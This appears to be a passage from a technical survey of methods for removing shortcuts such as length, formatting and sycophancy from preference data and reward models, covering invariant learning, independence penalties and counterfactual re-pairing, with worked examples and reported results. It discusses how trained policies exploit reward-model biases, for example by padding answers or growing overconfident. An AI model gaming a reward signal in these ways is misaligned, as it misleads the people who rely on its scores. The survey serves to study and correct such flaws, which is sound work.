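This requirement is stricter than IRM's, because the relevant features must be equally common in every environment. If one response generator wrote better answers than another, quality would help identify the environment, and this kind of training would tend to remove information about quality. ICIL also assumes that the data contain everything that affects the expert's actions.

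In one test, the policy had to predict when doctors would put intensive-care patients on a ventilator. Bica and colleagues added misleading variables that matched the doctors' decision 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments but 80% of the time in the test environment. ICIL agreed with the doctors in 85.5% of cases. Four standard imitation methods scored between 78.3% and 79.4%, and adding the IRMv1 penalty improved only one of them, from 78.3% to 79.1%. On simulated control tasks, they found that the penalty generally did not help and made training less stable.

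In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with language models and preference pairs, but the task was to recommend businesses, films or books. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy instead of a separate reward model. After ordinary DPO training, the model recommended popular items more often and rare items less often.

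CausalDPO infers environments by clustering the model's internal representations of the examples in each batch. It then penalizes the model when its output distribution differs between clusters. On Yelp data with a shift in item popularity, the correct item was among the model's top ten 1.53% of the time, compared with 1.02% for the best competing method. The gains were smaller for films (0.61% against 0.55%) and books (0.64% against 0.59%). CausalDPO also did better than other DPO methods on data without a shift, so removing shortcuts was probably not the only reason it did better.

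Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, showed how much harm unequal reliability can do. They presented each safety, moral or mathematical problem in several forms and treated the forms as environments. A program could check multiple-choice answers, but a language model, which is less reliable, had to judge open-ended ones. The researchers trained a policy with V-REx, a relative of IRM that penalizes the variance of the loss across environments. The table gives the percentage of problems the policy got right in every form.

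| | No penalty | V-REx | Anchored penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 71.15 | 35.40 | 84.62 |
| Moral reasoning | 34.31 | 7.15 | 59.85 |
| Mathematics | 64.60 | 60.71 | 63.72 |

V-REx can reduce the variance by making the policy worse on the reliable forms, and it seems to have done so. It did less harm in mathematics, where a program could check most of the forms. Wang and colleagues instead proposed an anchored penalty, which uses the loss on the reliable forms as a fixed target, so training can close the gap only by changing behaviour on the other forms.

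Anchoring would not solve the problem of careless raters. If agreement is 75% in a careful group and 65% in a noisier one, the lowest possible losses for a model that uses only quality are 0.56 and 0.65, respectively. Even if the model judged quality perfectly, its loss would be higher on the noisier group.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) does train language reward models, but it uses labelled comparisons from one domain and unlabelled data from another. IRM is based on comparing how well a feature predicts the label in different environments, and this method doesn't do that because only one domain has labels. In one test, the model had to pick the odd item out of five foods. A model trained on lists of four fruits and one other food could succeed by rewarding anything that isn't a fruit. Models trained only on the labelled category often scored near chance (20%)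 on a new category, while the paper's method learned the intended rule.

### Inferring environments from the data

If nobody has recorded useful environments, a training method can try to infer them. One such method, EIIL, starts with a reference model that relies on the shortcut, then divides the data into two groups so that the shortcut's link to the label differs as much as possible between them. If the reference model looks only at length, one group would contain the comparisons that the longer response won and the other those that it lost, so IRM would reject length.

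The method depends on knowing that the reference model has learned the shortcut and not the wanted features. Suppose the better response wins 85% of comparisons and the longer one wins 80%, and the developer uses an ordinary reward model as the reference. This model prefers the better response even when it is shorter, so the method groups the comparisons by whether the better response won. If quality and length are independent given the winner, the longer response wins 80% of the time in both groups, so IRM would keep length and reject quality.

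The pooled data cannot show that this result is wrong, because they contain two features that predict the choice and no indication of which one the designer wants. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that methods of this kind need prior knowledge of the shortcut.

Chen and colleagues also derived two conditions that the inferred groups must meet even when the reference model is suitable:

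- **Falsity exposure.** If some function of the shortcuts has the same link to the label in every group, it must be useless for predicting the label.
- **Label balance.** The proportions of the labels must be the same in every group.

The first condition can fail with only two shortcuts. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of comparisons and the more heavily formatted one wins 70%, with length and formatting again independent given the winner. A reference model that uses both features favors the longer response whenever the two conflict, so EIIL again divides the comparisons by whether the longer response won. Formatting predicts the winner 70% of the time in both groups, so IRM keeps it. Chen and colleagues proved this for a general version of the example.

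The second condition can fail on real data. When EIIL divided MultiNLI into two groups, the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in the first group but only 0.17 in the second.

Chen and colleagues proposed SCILL, a method meant to satisfy both conditions. It keeps dividing the data until the reference model's predictions are no longer related to the label within any group, then reweights the examples to balance the labels. They tested it on digit images with two artificial shortcuts, a colour and a patch, and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap is misleading. All the methods except ordinary training used the IRMv1 penalty, and they chose settings without the test data.

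| Test accuracy, % | Digits with two shortcuts | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.6 | 64.9 |
| EIIL | 50.6 | 65.4 |
| SCILL | 62.5 | 69.1 |
| SCILL without reweighting | 51.0 | 64.3 |

A model that ignored both shortcuts would reach about 75% on the digits, so SCILL recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy. SCILL's guarantee requires the shortcut to be independent of the wanted features given the label. Length probably doesn't meet this condition in preference data, since thorough answers tend to be longer whether or not they win.

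### What comparisons must contain

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar start from a more basic question, which is when a set of comparisons can show what raters would choose between responses they have not seen. They treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. Three assumptions are sufficient:

- **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the one that this rater would make if given this prompt and these responses.
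- **Unconfoundedness.** No unrecorded factor affects both which texts a rater sees and which response the rater would prefer.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of a prompt and two responses has some chance of appearing in the data.

No dataset can cover every possible text, so two assumptions about features replace positivity. *Latent sufficiency* means that a limited set of features captures everything in the text that affects the reward. *Latent positivity* means that every combination of these features has some chance of appearing.

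In the earlier medical example, expertise is such a factor, so unconfoundedness fails. Recording who is an expert would let the reward model estimate each group's preferences separately, but only if both groups rate the full range of answers. If experts and laypeople were instead used as two environments for IRM, the link between jargon and raters' choices would vary between them, so IRM would tend to discard jargon even for the experts who want it.

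Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and instruction following, to measure the effect of weak latent positivity. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, and used it to label the comparisons. They then built training sets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. In the out-of-distribution test data, the scores were negatively correlated.

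| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar data, % | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy, % | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

Accuracy on similar data hardly changed, so ordinary validation would have missed most of the problem. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, close to its value in the setting where accuracy fell by 8 points. Both features caused the label in this experiment, and neither was a shortcut. The model had too few examples in which they differed to learn how much each one mattered.

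In their second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied confounding by varying how often a rater's aim matched the type of prompt, from half of the time to always. They used a version of HH-RLHF in which earlier researchers had given every pair two synthetic labels, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They compared three reward models, all of which used the rater's aim. One took it as an extra input, and another had a separate output for each aim. The third also had separate outputs, but it was trained adversarially to keep information about the aim, a proxy for the type of prompt, out of its representation.

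When aim and prompt type always matched in training, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched test examples. Their accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatched examples. Separate outputs improved accuracy further, and the adversary helped most when confounding was strong. These design changes could thus help a model learn more from a few mismatched examples but could not replace them.

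Real datasets seldom record what a rater was aiming for. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring their aims from other information about the raters. They regard randomly assigning prompts and responses to a representative group of raters as the gold standard, and they favour collecting new data in which researchers deliberately vary the features. They note that weaker assumptions might be enough with data from several environments, but they leave that case to future work.

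### When raters themselves prefer longer answers

Even perfect data on what raters would choose may not show what a reward model should reward. Suppose raters really like long answers, so that being longer multiplies a response's odds of winning by 1.5, while being better multiplies them by 3, whoever wrote the responses. In the Bradley–Terry model, these are weights of log 1.5 = 0.41 on length and log 3 = 1.10 on quality.

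If two environments use different response generators, the better response might be the longer one in 80% of pairs in one environment and only 20% in the other.

| | Better response longer in 80% of pairs | Better response longer in 20% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons the better response wins | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Best weight on quality alone | 1.31 | 0.83 |
| Best weights on quality and length together | 1.10 and 0.41 | 1.10 and 0.41 |

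Predicting the label from quality alone fails the invariance test, but predicting it from both quality and length passes. IRM therefore keeps length, because it is designed to find stable causes of the label and length is one here. More environments of this kind would not change the result.

Comparing environments can reveal a preference for longer responses only if that preference varies between them. Suppose one group of raters prefers longer responses and another is indifferent to length, and the better response is the longer one in half of the pairs. The best weight on length is then 0.41 for the first group and 0 for the second, so IRM rejects length. Even in this favourable case, the best weight on quality alone is 1.06 for the first group and 1.10 for the second, so quality is only approximately invariant. If both groups liked length equally, their choices would provide no evidence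 against using it.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes this situation in Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public preference dataset. The paper's reward model learns to use surface cues that do predict which response wins in that data, so using them is an error only relative to what the designer wanted. Bica and colleagues similarly warn that imitating an expert successfully can do harm if the expert's policy is flawed.

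Calling length a shortcut is a judgement about what the model should reward. A designer might reasonably decide that length should not affect the reward at all, or that extra detail should raise it when the user asks for detail but padding never should. If raters in every environment favor padding, the designer has to tell the training method that padding is unwanted.

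## Penalizing dependence on a named attribute

A designer who knows that padding is unwanted can directly penalize the reward model during training for scoring responses by their length. This approach needs no environments, but the designer has to name the attribute and measure it in every response. Methods that split the model's representation sometimes avoid both steps.

### Counterfactual invariance

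Veitch and colleagues define counterfactual invariance formally. Let X be the text, Z the attribute, and X(z) the same text with only the attribute changed to z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

For a reward model, X is a prompt and its response, and f is the score. An invariant score can use only the part of the text that the attribute does not affect. If the attribute is length, that part might include whether the main claim is correct, but not how many examples fit in the response.

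The definition implies that an invariant score must be statistically independent of the attribute. Veitch and colleagues use this implication because they can check it in ordinary data, without the missing alternative texts. The independence holds either across all the data or only among texts with the same label, depending on how the attribute came to be associated with the label.

| Causal structure | Example | An invariant score is independent of the attribute |
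|---|---|---|
| Causal, with confounding | Expert users get more jargon and also prefer detailed answers | Across all the data |
| Causal, with selection | The dataset keeps only comparisons on which raters agreed | Given the label |
| Anti-causal | A language model writes a better or a worse response on request | Given the label |

The reason lies in the paths that connect the attribute to the part of the text it does not affect.

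`confounding: rest of text → label ← hidden cause → attribute`

`selection: rest of text → label → kept in data ← attribute`

`anti-causal: rest of text ← label ← hidden cause → attribute`

A path carries no correlation if two arrows meet head to head at some variable, unless the analysis holds that variable fixed. With confounding, the arrows meet at the label, so the rest of the text is independent of the attribute unless the analysis covers only, say, the chosen responses. With selection, they meet at inclusion in the dataset. Inclusion is fixed for every comparison in the dataset, so the path can carry correlation. Holding the label fixed blocks the path, both here and in the anti-causal case.

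The result for selection also requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that once the attribute is known, the rest of the text contains all the text's information about the label. A preference dataset could easily have both confounding and selection, and neither result for causal data covers datasets with both.

### Independence does not guarantee invariance

A score can satisfy the right independence condition without being invariant, although every invariant score satisfies it. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to long answers on programming questions and to short answers on trivia questions. If there are equally many questions of each kind, and half of the answers to each kind are long, then half of the long answers and half of the short ones get high scores, so the score is independent of length. But switching any answer between long and short would change its score,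 so a policy could exploit the reward model by padding its code explanations and trimming its trivia answers.

Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that this gap can be as wide as possible. For a score with two values, no set of independence conditions limits how often changing the attribute would change the score. They also proved that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant only if it depends on no input that the attribute affects. If the attribute affects every input, only a constant function is invariant. This is a concern when the attribute is length, because it is hard to say what would stay the same in a response if it were twice as long.

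Veitch and colleagues call this gap a fundamental restriction of observational data. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether an independence penalty brings a model close to invariance.

### Measuring dependence with maximum mean discrepancy

The usual penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. It is the largest difference between their averages that any function from a chosen family can produce. In practice, one computes it from a kernel k, which measures how similar two scores are. If a and a′ are random scores from one group of responses, and b and b′ are random scores from another, then

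MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2·E[k(a, b)]

With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose that all short responses score 0, while half of the long ones score −1 and half score 1. Both groups average 0 and the correlation with length is zero, but with k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the squared MMD is 0.35.

Veitch and colleagues added two versions of such a penalty to the training of BERT classifiers. The unconditional version compares all texts that have the attribute with all those that lack it, while the conditional version makes this comparison separately for each label. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews to carry an artificial attribute correlated with the rating. They then switched the attribute in each review and counted how often the predicted label changed.

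The data were anti-causal, so the conditional penalty was the right one. It reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4% with little effect on accuracy. The best result with the unconditional penalty was 2.8%, and accuracy fell when that penalty was strong enough to improve invariance.

In another anti-causal task, the unconditional penalty made the classifier more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. On causal data with confounding, the unconditional penalty gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed. These results support matching the penalty to the causal structure, at least for text classifiers.

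### A causal reward model

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied this approach to language reward models. They sort responses into M bins by the attribute, for example by length, and penalize differences between the bins:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) + λ · Σ_{m, m′} MMD( P_m, P_m′ )

Here P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and the sum covers all pairs of bins. The unconditional variant bins chosen and rejected responses together, while the conditional variant computes the penalty separately for each group.

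The paper's causal graph supports only the unconditional variant. In that graph, the attribute can directly influence the rater's choice, and the implied independence holds across all the data. Wang and colleagues justify the conditional variant on practical grounds, arguing that developers mostly care about generating responses like the chosen ones.

All four of their tests used Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, and in each they trained policies on the reward models with reinforcement learning.

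Each prompt in the sycophancy test contained a question and a suggested answer. The researchers put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response in 80% of pairs and at the start of the rejected one in the other 20%. They then drew 50 responses to each test prompt from the trained policy and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

| Reward model | Prompts on which all 50 responses contained the phrase |
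|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The ranking fits the theory of Veitch and colleagues. The label determined which responses got the phrase, so the data were anti-causal with respect to the phrase. Responses with the phrase were chosen 80% of the time and those without it 20%, so a score that is independent of the phrase across all the data cannot track the label well. A score that is independent of the phrase among responses with the same label still can.

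The size of the improvement is harder to judge because a prompt counted only if all 50 responses contained the phrase. If every response had the same 97% chance of containing it, the policy would score only 22%. The suggested answer in the paper's template was also correct, so the phrase was true. The test therefore shows that the penalty weakened a planted habit of using the phrase, but not that it stopped a policy from endorsing users' errors.

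**Length.** Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions with compared responses, using different bins, penalty strengths and KL coefficients. They compared these with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward model, many of them with a direct penalty on length. At a given length, policies from both causal variants tended to beat the starting model more often than the baseline policies did. The baseline had been tuned about as thoroughly, which makes this one of the paper's stronger results. They also had the reward models rank 50 responses to each prompt. Stronger penalties moved shorter responses up the ranking, which reduces a bias towards long responses but could eventually create a bias against them.

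The researchers filtered reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon so that every positive review in the training data was linked to one concept, such as food or music. The policy had to classify each review as positive or negative. Bias@C measures how far mentioning the concept shifts the policy's predictions, with zero meaning no shift. The table averages Bias@C over three concepts per dataset, ignoring the direction of the shift.

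| | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the concept is present, ordinary | 70.1% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Accuracy when the concept is present, unconditional | 97.7% | 88.0% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy when the concept is present, conditional | 98.6% | 57.6% | 82.4% |
| Size of Bias@C, ordinary | 13.9 | 18.2 | 9.9 |
| Size of Bias@C, unconditional | 3.8 | 11.7 | 2.3 |
| Size of Bias@C, conditional | 0.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 |

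The conditional variant had the smaller average bias on all three datasets, but its accuracy on IMDB fell by 9 to 21 points for every concept, whether or not the review mentioned it. For reviews that mentioned music, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 55.7%, close to chance. A low bias score means little at that accuracy, because a policy that guesses at random has no bias either. The unconditional variant raised accuracy on IMDB but slightly lowered it on Amazon. Neither variant was reliably better, and Wang and colleagues left the trade-off between them to future work.

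To test for discrimination, the researchers selected 35,567 comparisons from HH-RLHF that mentioned age, gender or race, and sorted them into 60 bins, one for each combination of groups. They then asked the policies for decisions about people, such as who should have priority for a kidney transplant, and estimated how much each characteristic affected the answers. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. Most of the improvement came from questions that suggested race and gender only through a name. On those questions, however, the conditional penalty raised the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. Win rates on general prompts changed little.

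Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) found much smaller benefits in an outside comparison, *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They trained small reward models on BERT representations and varied how often the shortcut matched the label in the test data. The penalty raised worst-case accuracy from 47% to 54% for a planted agreement phrase and from 31% to 34% for concepts. Random scoring reached 49% in both tests.

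Ng and colleagues were testing a rival method, and their model was far smaller than Llama-3. They may also have had to implement the penalty themselves, since *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) left the penalty out of a similar comparison because its code was not public.

### Penalizing several shortcuts at once

Binning becomes impractical with many attributes because each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Ye and colleagues' method, PRISM, instead gives each response a list of numerical features. Simple rules measure length and lexical diversity (the share of distinct words in a response). GPT-4o rates other features, including sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness, from 0 to 10.

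If s_j is the value of feature j and D is the score difference between the chosen and the rejected response, the loss is

loss = −log σ( D − λ₁·K ) + λ₂ · Σ_j corr(r, s_j)²

K = Σ_j α_j · exp( −( s_j(y⁺) − s_j(y⁻) )² / ω_j² )

The weights α_j add up to 1, and ω_j sets how quickly similarity falls off. The kernel term K is 1 when the two responses have identical features and close to 0 when their features are very different. Subtracting λ₁·K from the score difference gives more weight in training to pairs with similar features, where the shortcuts cannot explain the rater's choice. This effect is small because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 in the experiments, so no pair gains more than about 10% in weight.

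The decorrelation term probably matters more. It adds up the squared correlations between the score and each feature over a batch of responses. Unlike MMD, it captures only linear relationships, so a reward model that preferred medium-length responses to both short and long ones could have zero correlation with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* similarly criticizes many earlier methods of correcting length bias for assuming that the bias is linear.

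Including helpfulness is puzzling, because the loss treats every listed feature as a shortcut. If GPT-4o rates helpfulness well, making the score uncorrelated with those ratings would remove much of what a reward model should measure. The low value of λ₂, also at most 0.1, may have limited the damage.

On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8, compared with 87.0 for the next-best method in the paper's table and about 84.7 for an ordinary reward model with the same base model. On RM-Bench, PRISM's reported score was 71.0, compared with 70.1 for the next best, but the scores listed for the three difficulty levels average 71.3.

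| RM-Bench accuracy, % | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (next best overall) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B (best on hard level) | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 |

PRISM's lead comes from the easy and normal levels. On the hard level, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, five of the twelve other models did better and PRISM was right less than half the time. A method for removing shortcuts should help most on this level. The other models were trained on different data, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the penalties. The main experiments also do not test the two terms separately.

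On RM-Bench, the ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and somewhat with tone and sycophancy, while PRISM's correlations with these shortcuts were all close to zero. Ye and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies with direct preference optimization and to choose the best of eight responses. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each response with one from GPT-4, PRISM led to higher win rates than an ordinary reward model and two rival methods, with responses of moderate length. These win rates are better evidence of a benefit than the low correlations, because the training loss directly reduces the correlations.

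### When longer answers really are better

A more serious objection to these penalties is that an attribute can be a shortcut and still correlate with quality. Suppose raters judge only quality, every comparison pairs a good response with a poor one, and 70% of the good responses are long but only 30% of the poor ones are. An ideal reward model would give good responses 1 point and poor ones 0, whatever their length. Since 70% of long responses are good and only 30% of short ones are, long responses would score 0.4 points higher on average.

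Padding an answer doesn't change its ideal score, but the unconditional penalty still applies to the 0.4-point gap between the average scores of long and short answers. Training can shrink the gap by giving quality less weight or by deducting points for length. Deducting 0.4 points from long answers would make the averages equal, but a good long answer would then score 0.6 and a good short one 1, so a policy could score higher by leaving out useful material.

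Veitch and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that their results assume the part of the text unaffected by the attribute is also statistically independent of it, apart from the link through the label. If a common cause links the two, as when a careful writer produces answers that are both correct and long, the penalty discards more information than it should.

Conditioning on the label helps because it compares long chosen responses with short chosen ones, and long rejected responses with short rejected ones. In the example, how much it helps depends on how reliably raters choose the good response:

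| Raters choose the good response | Gap across all responses | Gap given the label |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 90% of the time | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 95% of the time | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Always | 0.40 | 0 |

If raters are always right, quality can be inferred exactly from the label, so the conditional penalty doesn't penalize the ideal score. When raters are right 75% of the time, conditioning on the label removes less than a quarter of the problem. Conditioning helps even less with real comparisons, because quality has many levels and a chosen response is only known to have beaten one other response, so it can be worse than a rejected response to a different prompt.

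Conditioning can also introduce an error if raters prefer longer responses. Suppose quality and length are unrelated, and raters choose the good response 70% of the time when the lengths are equal, 90% when only the good one is long and 50% when only the poor one is long. Then 75% of the short chosen responses are good, but only 67% of the long ones, because length helped some poor responses to win. The gap is the same size among rejected responses. The conditional penalty would therefore favour a small bonus for length, whereas the unconditional penalty would correctly leave the ideal score unchanged.

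Neither penalty helps when length itself makes an answer better, for instance by leaving room for a worked example. The worked example is then in the part of the text that length affects, so an invariant score has to ignore it. Veitch and colleagues proved that the best invariant predictor can perform worse in the worst case than another predictor, because it leaves out such features even when they are useful in every environment. The problem here is that the penalty targets length, while the designer wants to penalize padding, which is much harder to measure.

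### Comparing responses to different prompts

These penalties also compare scores across prompts, whereas a policy chooses among responses to the same prompt. Suppose half of the prompts have answers of 50 and 100 words, the other half have answers of 400 and 500, and the reward model gives the longer answer to each prompt one extra point. With a split at 200 words, both bins contain the same mix of scores, so the unconditional penalty is zero. Narrower bins would detect this bias, but the relationship between score and length across all prompts can still differ from the relationship within each prompt.

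In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in practice when they tested a correction that subtracts from each score the typical score of responses of similar length. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length over five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer models all tended to score shorter responses higher after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was further from zero than before. On mathematics problems, the correction strengthened the within-prompt correlation in all four, this time with longer responses scoring higher. One model's accuracy in choosing the best of several solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

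This correction changes finished scores instead of adding a penalty to training, but it has the same goal as the unconditional penalty and PRISM's decorrelation term. All three pool responses to different prompts, so a near-zero correlation between score and length over a whole benchmark is weak evidence that a policy cannot exploit length. Computing the penalty from score differences between responses to the same prompt would address this weakness, but not the objection that longer answers may be better.

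### Shifting the pressure to another shortcut

Removing one shortcut can also make a policy rely on others. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted points for each token in the response. The table shows averages over four runs per setting. Confidence is the policy's stated probability that its own answers are right.

| | No length penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
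|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already tend to score low. They did not test this explanation directly, and the 41% accuracy estimate is uncertain (95% interval 29% to 52%). The experiment also used a fixed penalty per token, which is cruder than an independence penalty. Still, when any method lowers the reward for one attribute, the policy can exploit whatever else the reward model overrates. PRISM names several attributes at once, but it would not have covered this case because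 stated confidence is not one of them.

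## Training on edited and re-paired responses

A designer can add training comparisons in which the shortcut no longer predicts the winner, instead of restricting the model with a penalty. Some methods create these comparisons by editing responses with a language model, while others pair existing responses with new prompts.

### How an edited pair works

A counterfactual pair consists of a response and a version of it edited to change one attribute and, ideally, nothing else. The edit is an intervention on that attribute, so it breaks the attribute's usual link to quality.

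In the earlier example with two websites, the better response won 75% of the pooled comparisons and the longer one won 80%. Suppose an editor copies every comparison, rewriting the two responses so that they swap lengths but keep their content, and the designer gives each copy the same label as its original. The longer response then wins 80% of the originals and 20% of the copies, or 50% overall, while the better response still wins 75%. With ordinary Bradley–Terry training on both sets, the best weight on length falls from 1.39 to 0, and the weight on quality stays at 1.10. The designer doesn't have to divide the data into environments or choose a penalty strength.

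The label on each copy is an assumption, since no rater compared the edited responses. If raters like long answers, some of them would have chosen differently after the swap, and copying the label overrides their preference. A designer who regards length as a shortcut wants this override, which IRM could not provide. But the designer has to be right about which edits are harmless.

The method also depends on the editor. If it fails to swap the lengths in one copy out of five, the longer response wins 56% of all comparisons and length keeps a weight of 0.24. If it cuts a useful example while shortening an answer, the copied label may be wrong. Editing can also create a new shortcut. If the edited response always lost its comparison, the reward model could lower its training loss by penalizing the editor's phrasing.

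### Finding the comparisons that length decided

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) use edits to find comparisons decided by length and to correct them. They assume that a response's content and length can be separated, that an editor can change either while preserving the other, and that a preference between responses of about the same length reflects content. They sort responses into five length bins and treat those in the same bin as equally long. A classifier checks whether each edit preserved the meaning.

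Suppose a reward model gives response A 3.0 points and the shorter response B 2.5. An editor removes filler and repetition from A until it is as long as B. If the shortened version scores 2.2, the ranking has flipped, which suggests that A ranked higher because of its length. Kim and colleagues make several such versions of both responses and flag the pair if more than half of the new comparisons flip.

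For a flagged pair, they add the shortened version of A and the original B to the training data, with B as the winner. They also add pairs of equal length in which an editor has removed or altered information in one response, so the original should win. They report that the method reduced length bias and led policies to write more concise responses.

The new label is the weak point because it comes from the reward model's own ranking rather than a rater. If shortening A removed something useful, B may be better than the shortened version but worse than A. Even at equal length, the model may be relying on another shortcut, such as formatting, which the new label would reinforce.

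*DynaCF* (2026) is more cautious with such pairs. It gives less weight in training to pairs whose ranking changes under harmless edits. This avoids adding a wrong label but adds no new information. If good answers in a dataset are nearly always long, giving doubtful pairs less weight doesn't supply good short answers.

### Comparing the biases with human judgements

People may not agree with a designer that a feature deserves no reward. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with human judges on pairs of responses in which one exaggerated a single feature: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human choice in about 40%. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with human preferences but +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

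The researchers then fine-tuned reward models on synthetic pairs designed to counteract these biases. Overall accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which model and people disagree | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Average gap between models and people in how often they prefer the exaggerated version | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |

The gap halved, but disagreement fell by only about a sixth. The gap can shrink more than disagreement because it compares only overall rates. If people preferred the exaggerated version in 40% of pairs, and a model did so in an unrelated 40%, the gap would be zero but they would disagree on 48% of pairs. Counterfactual training therefore did more to correct how often the models favoured a feature than to teach them when people want it.

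### Rewriting twice

Imperfect edits can also distort measurements of a reward model's biases. Comparing the scores of a response and its rewrite isolates the effect of an attribute, such as length, only if nothing else changes. But a language model that shortens a response may also correct its typos, make it more formal or remove formatting codes, and the reward model may react to those changes too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a method for estimating how much an attribute affects a reward model's scores.

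Suppose being long adds 0.5 points to a response's score, and the rewriter always tidies the prose, which adds 0.3 points the first time. The table shows how this affects one long and one short response.

| | Long original | Short original |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the original | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Score after rewriting to the other length | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Score after rewriting back | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Estimated effect of length, original against first rewrite | 0.2 | 0.8 |
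| Estimated effect of length, first rewrite against second | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite gives an estimate that is too low for long responses and too high for short ones. RATE compares the two rewrites instead. Both rewrites have tidy prose, so the effect of tidiness cancels out.

The correction assumes that the rewriter has the same side effects in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's own effect. If lengthening a response always introduced a new example, only the longer rewrite would have one, and the estimated effect of length would include the example's effect on the score.

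Training pairs need similar care because an original response and its rewrite differ in the rewriter's unintended changes as well as in the attribute. A designer could use two rewrites in each pair, or balance the data so that rewrites are preferred as often as they are rejected.

### Re-pairing responses with other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RRM*, avoid editing altogether. Their method, named after the robust reward model it is meant to produce, relies on a causal graph with two possible influences on the rater's choice:

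`prompt and responses → contextual signal → choice`

`responses → artifact → choice (?)`

The contextual signal is how well the responses meet the needs of the prompt. An artifact is anything that depends on the responses alone, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. The goal is a reward model in which artifacts do not directly affect the choice between responses. Ordinary comparisons cannot always show whether they do, because the signal and the artifact may be perfectly correlated in them.

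To break the correlation, Liu and colleagues give each prompt the responses to two other prompts. Together with its own two responses, this makes six responses and 15 possible pairs:

| Responses in the pair | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both written for this prompt | 1 | Original label |
| One written for this prompt | 8 | That response wins |
| Neither written for this prompt | 6 | Tie |

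The re-paired examples balance artifacts between winners and losers. Suppose 30% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones contain bold type. In the eight mixed pairs, half of the winners and half of the losers were originally chosen, and the rest were originally rejected, so bold type appears in 20% of winners and 20% of losers.

Training on these data weakens the correlation between artifact and choice but doesn't eliminate it, because the original comparisons are still in the data. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that it removes the arrow from artifact to choice is therefore too strong, although they present a proof. A flexible model can also fit every new label and keep the shortcut. Suppose it gives 0 points to a response that doesn't fit the prompt, 1 to one that fits, and 2 to one that fits and has bold type. This model fits the new labels because it ranks every response to the prompt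 above those written for other prompts and scores those others equally. It still prefers bold type when both responses fit the prompt, as they usually do during policy optimization.

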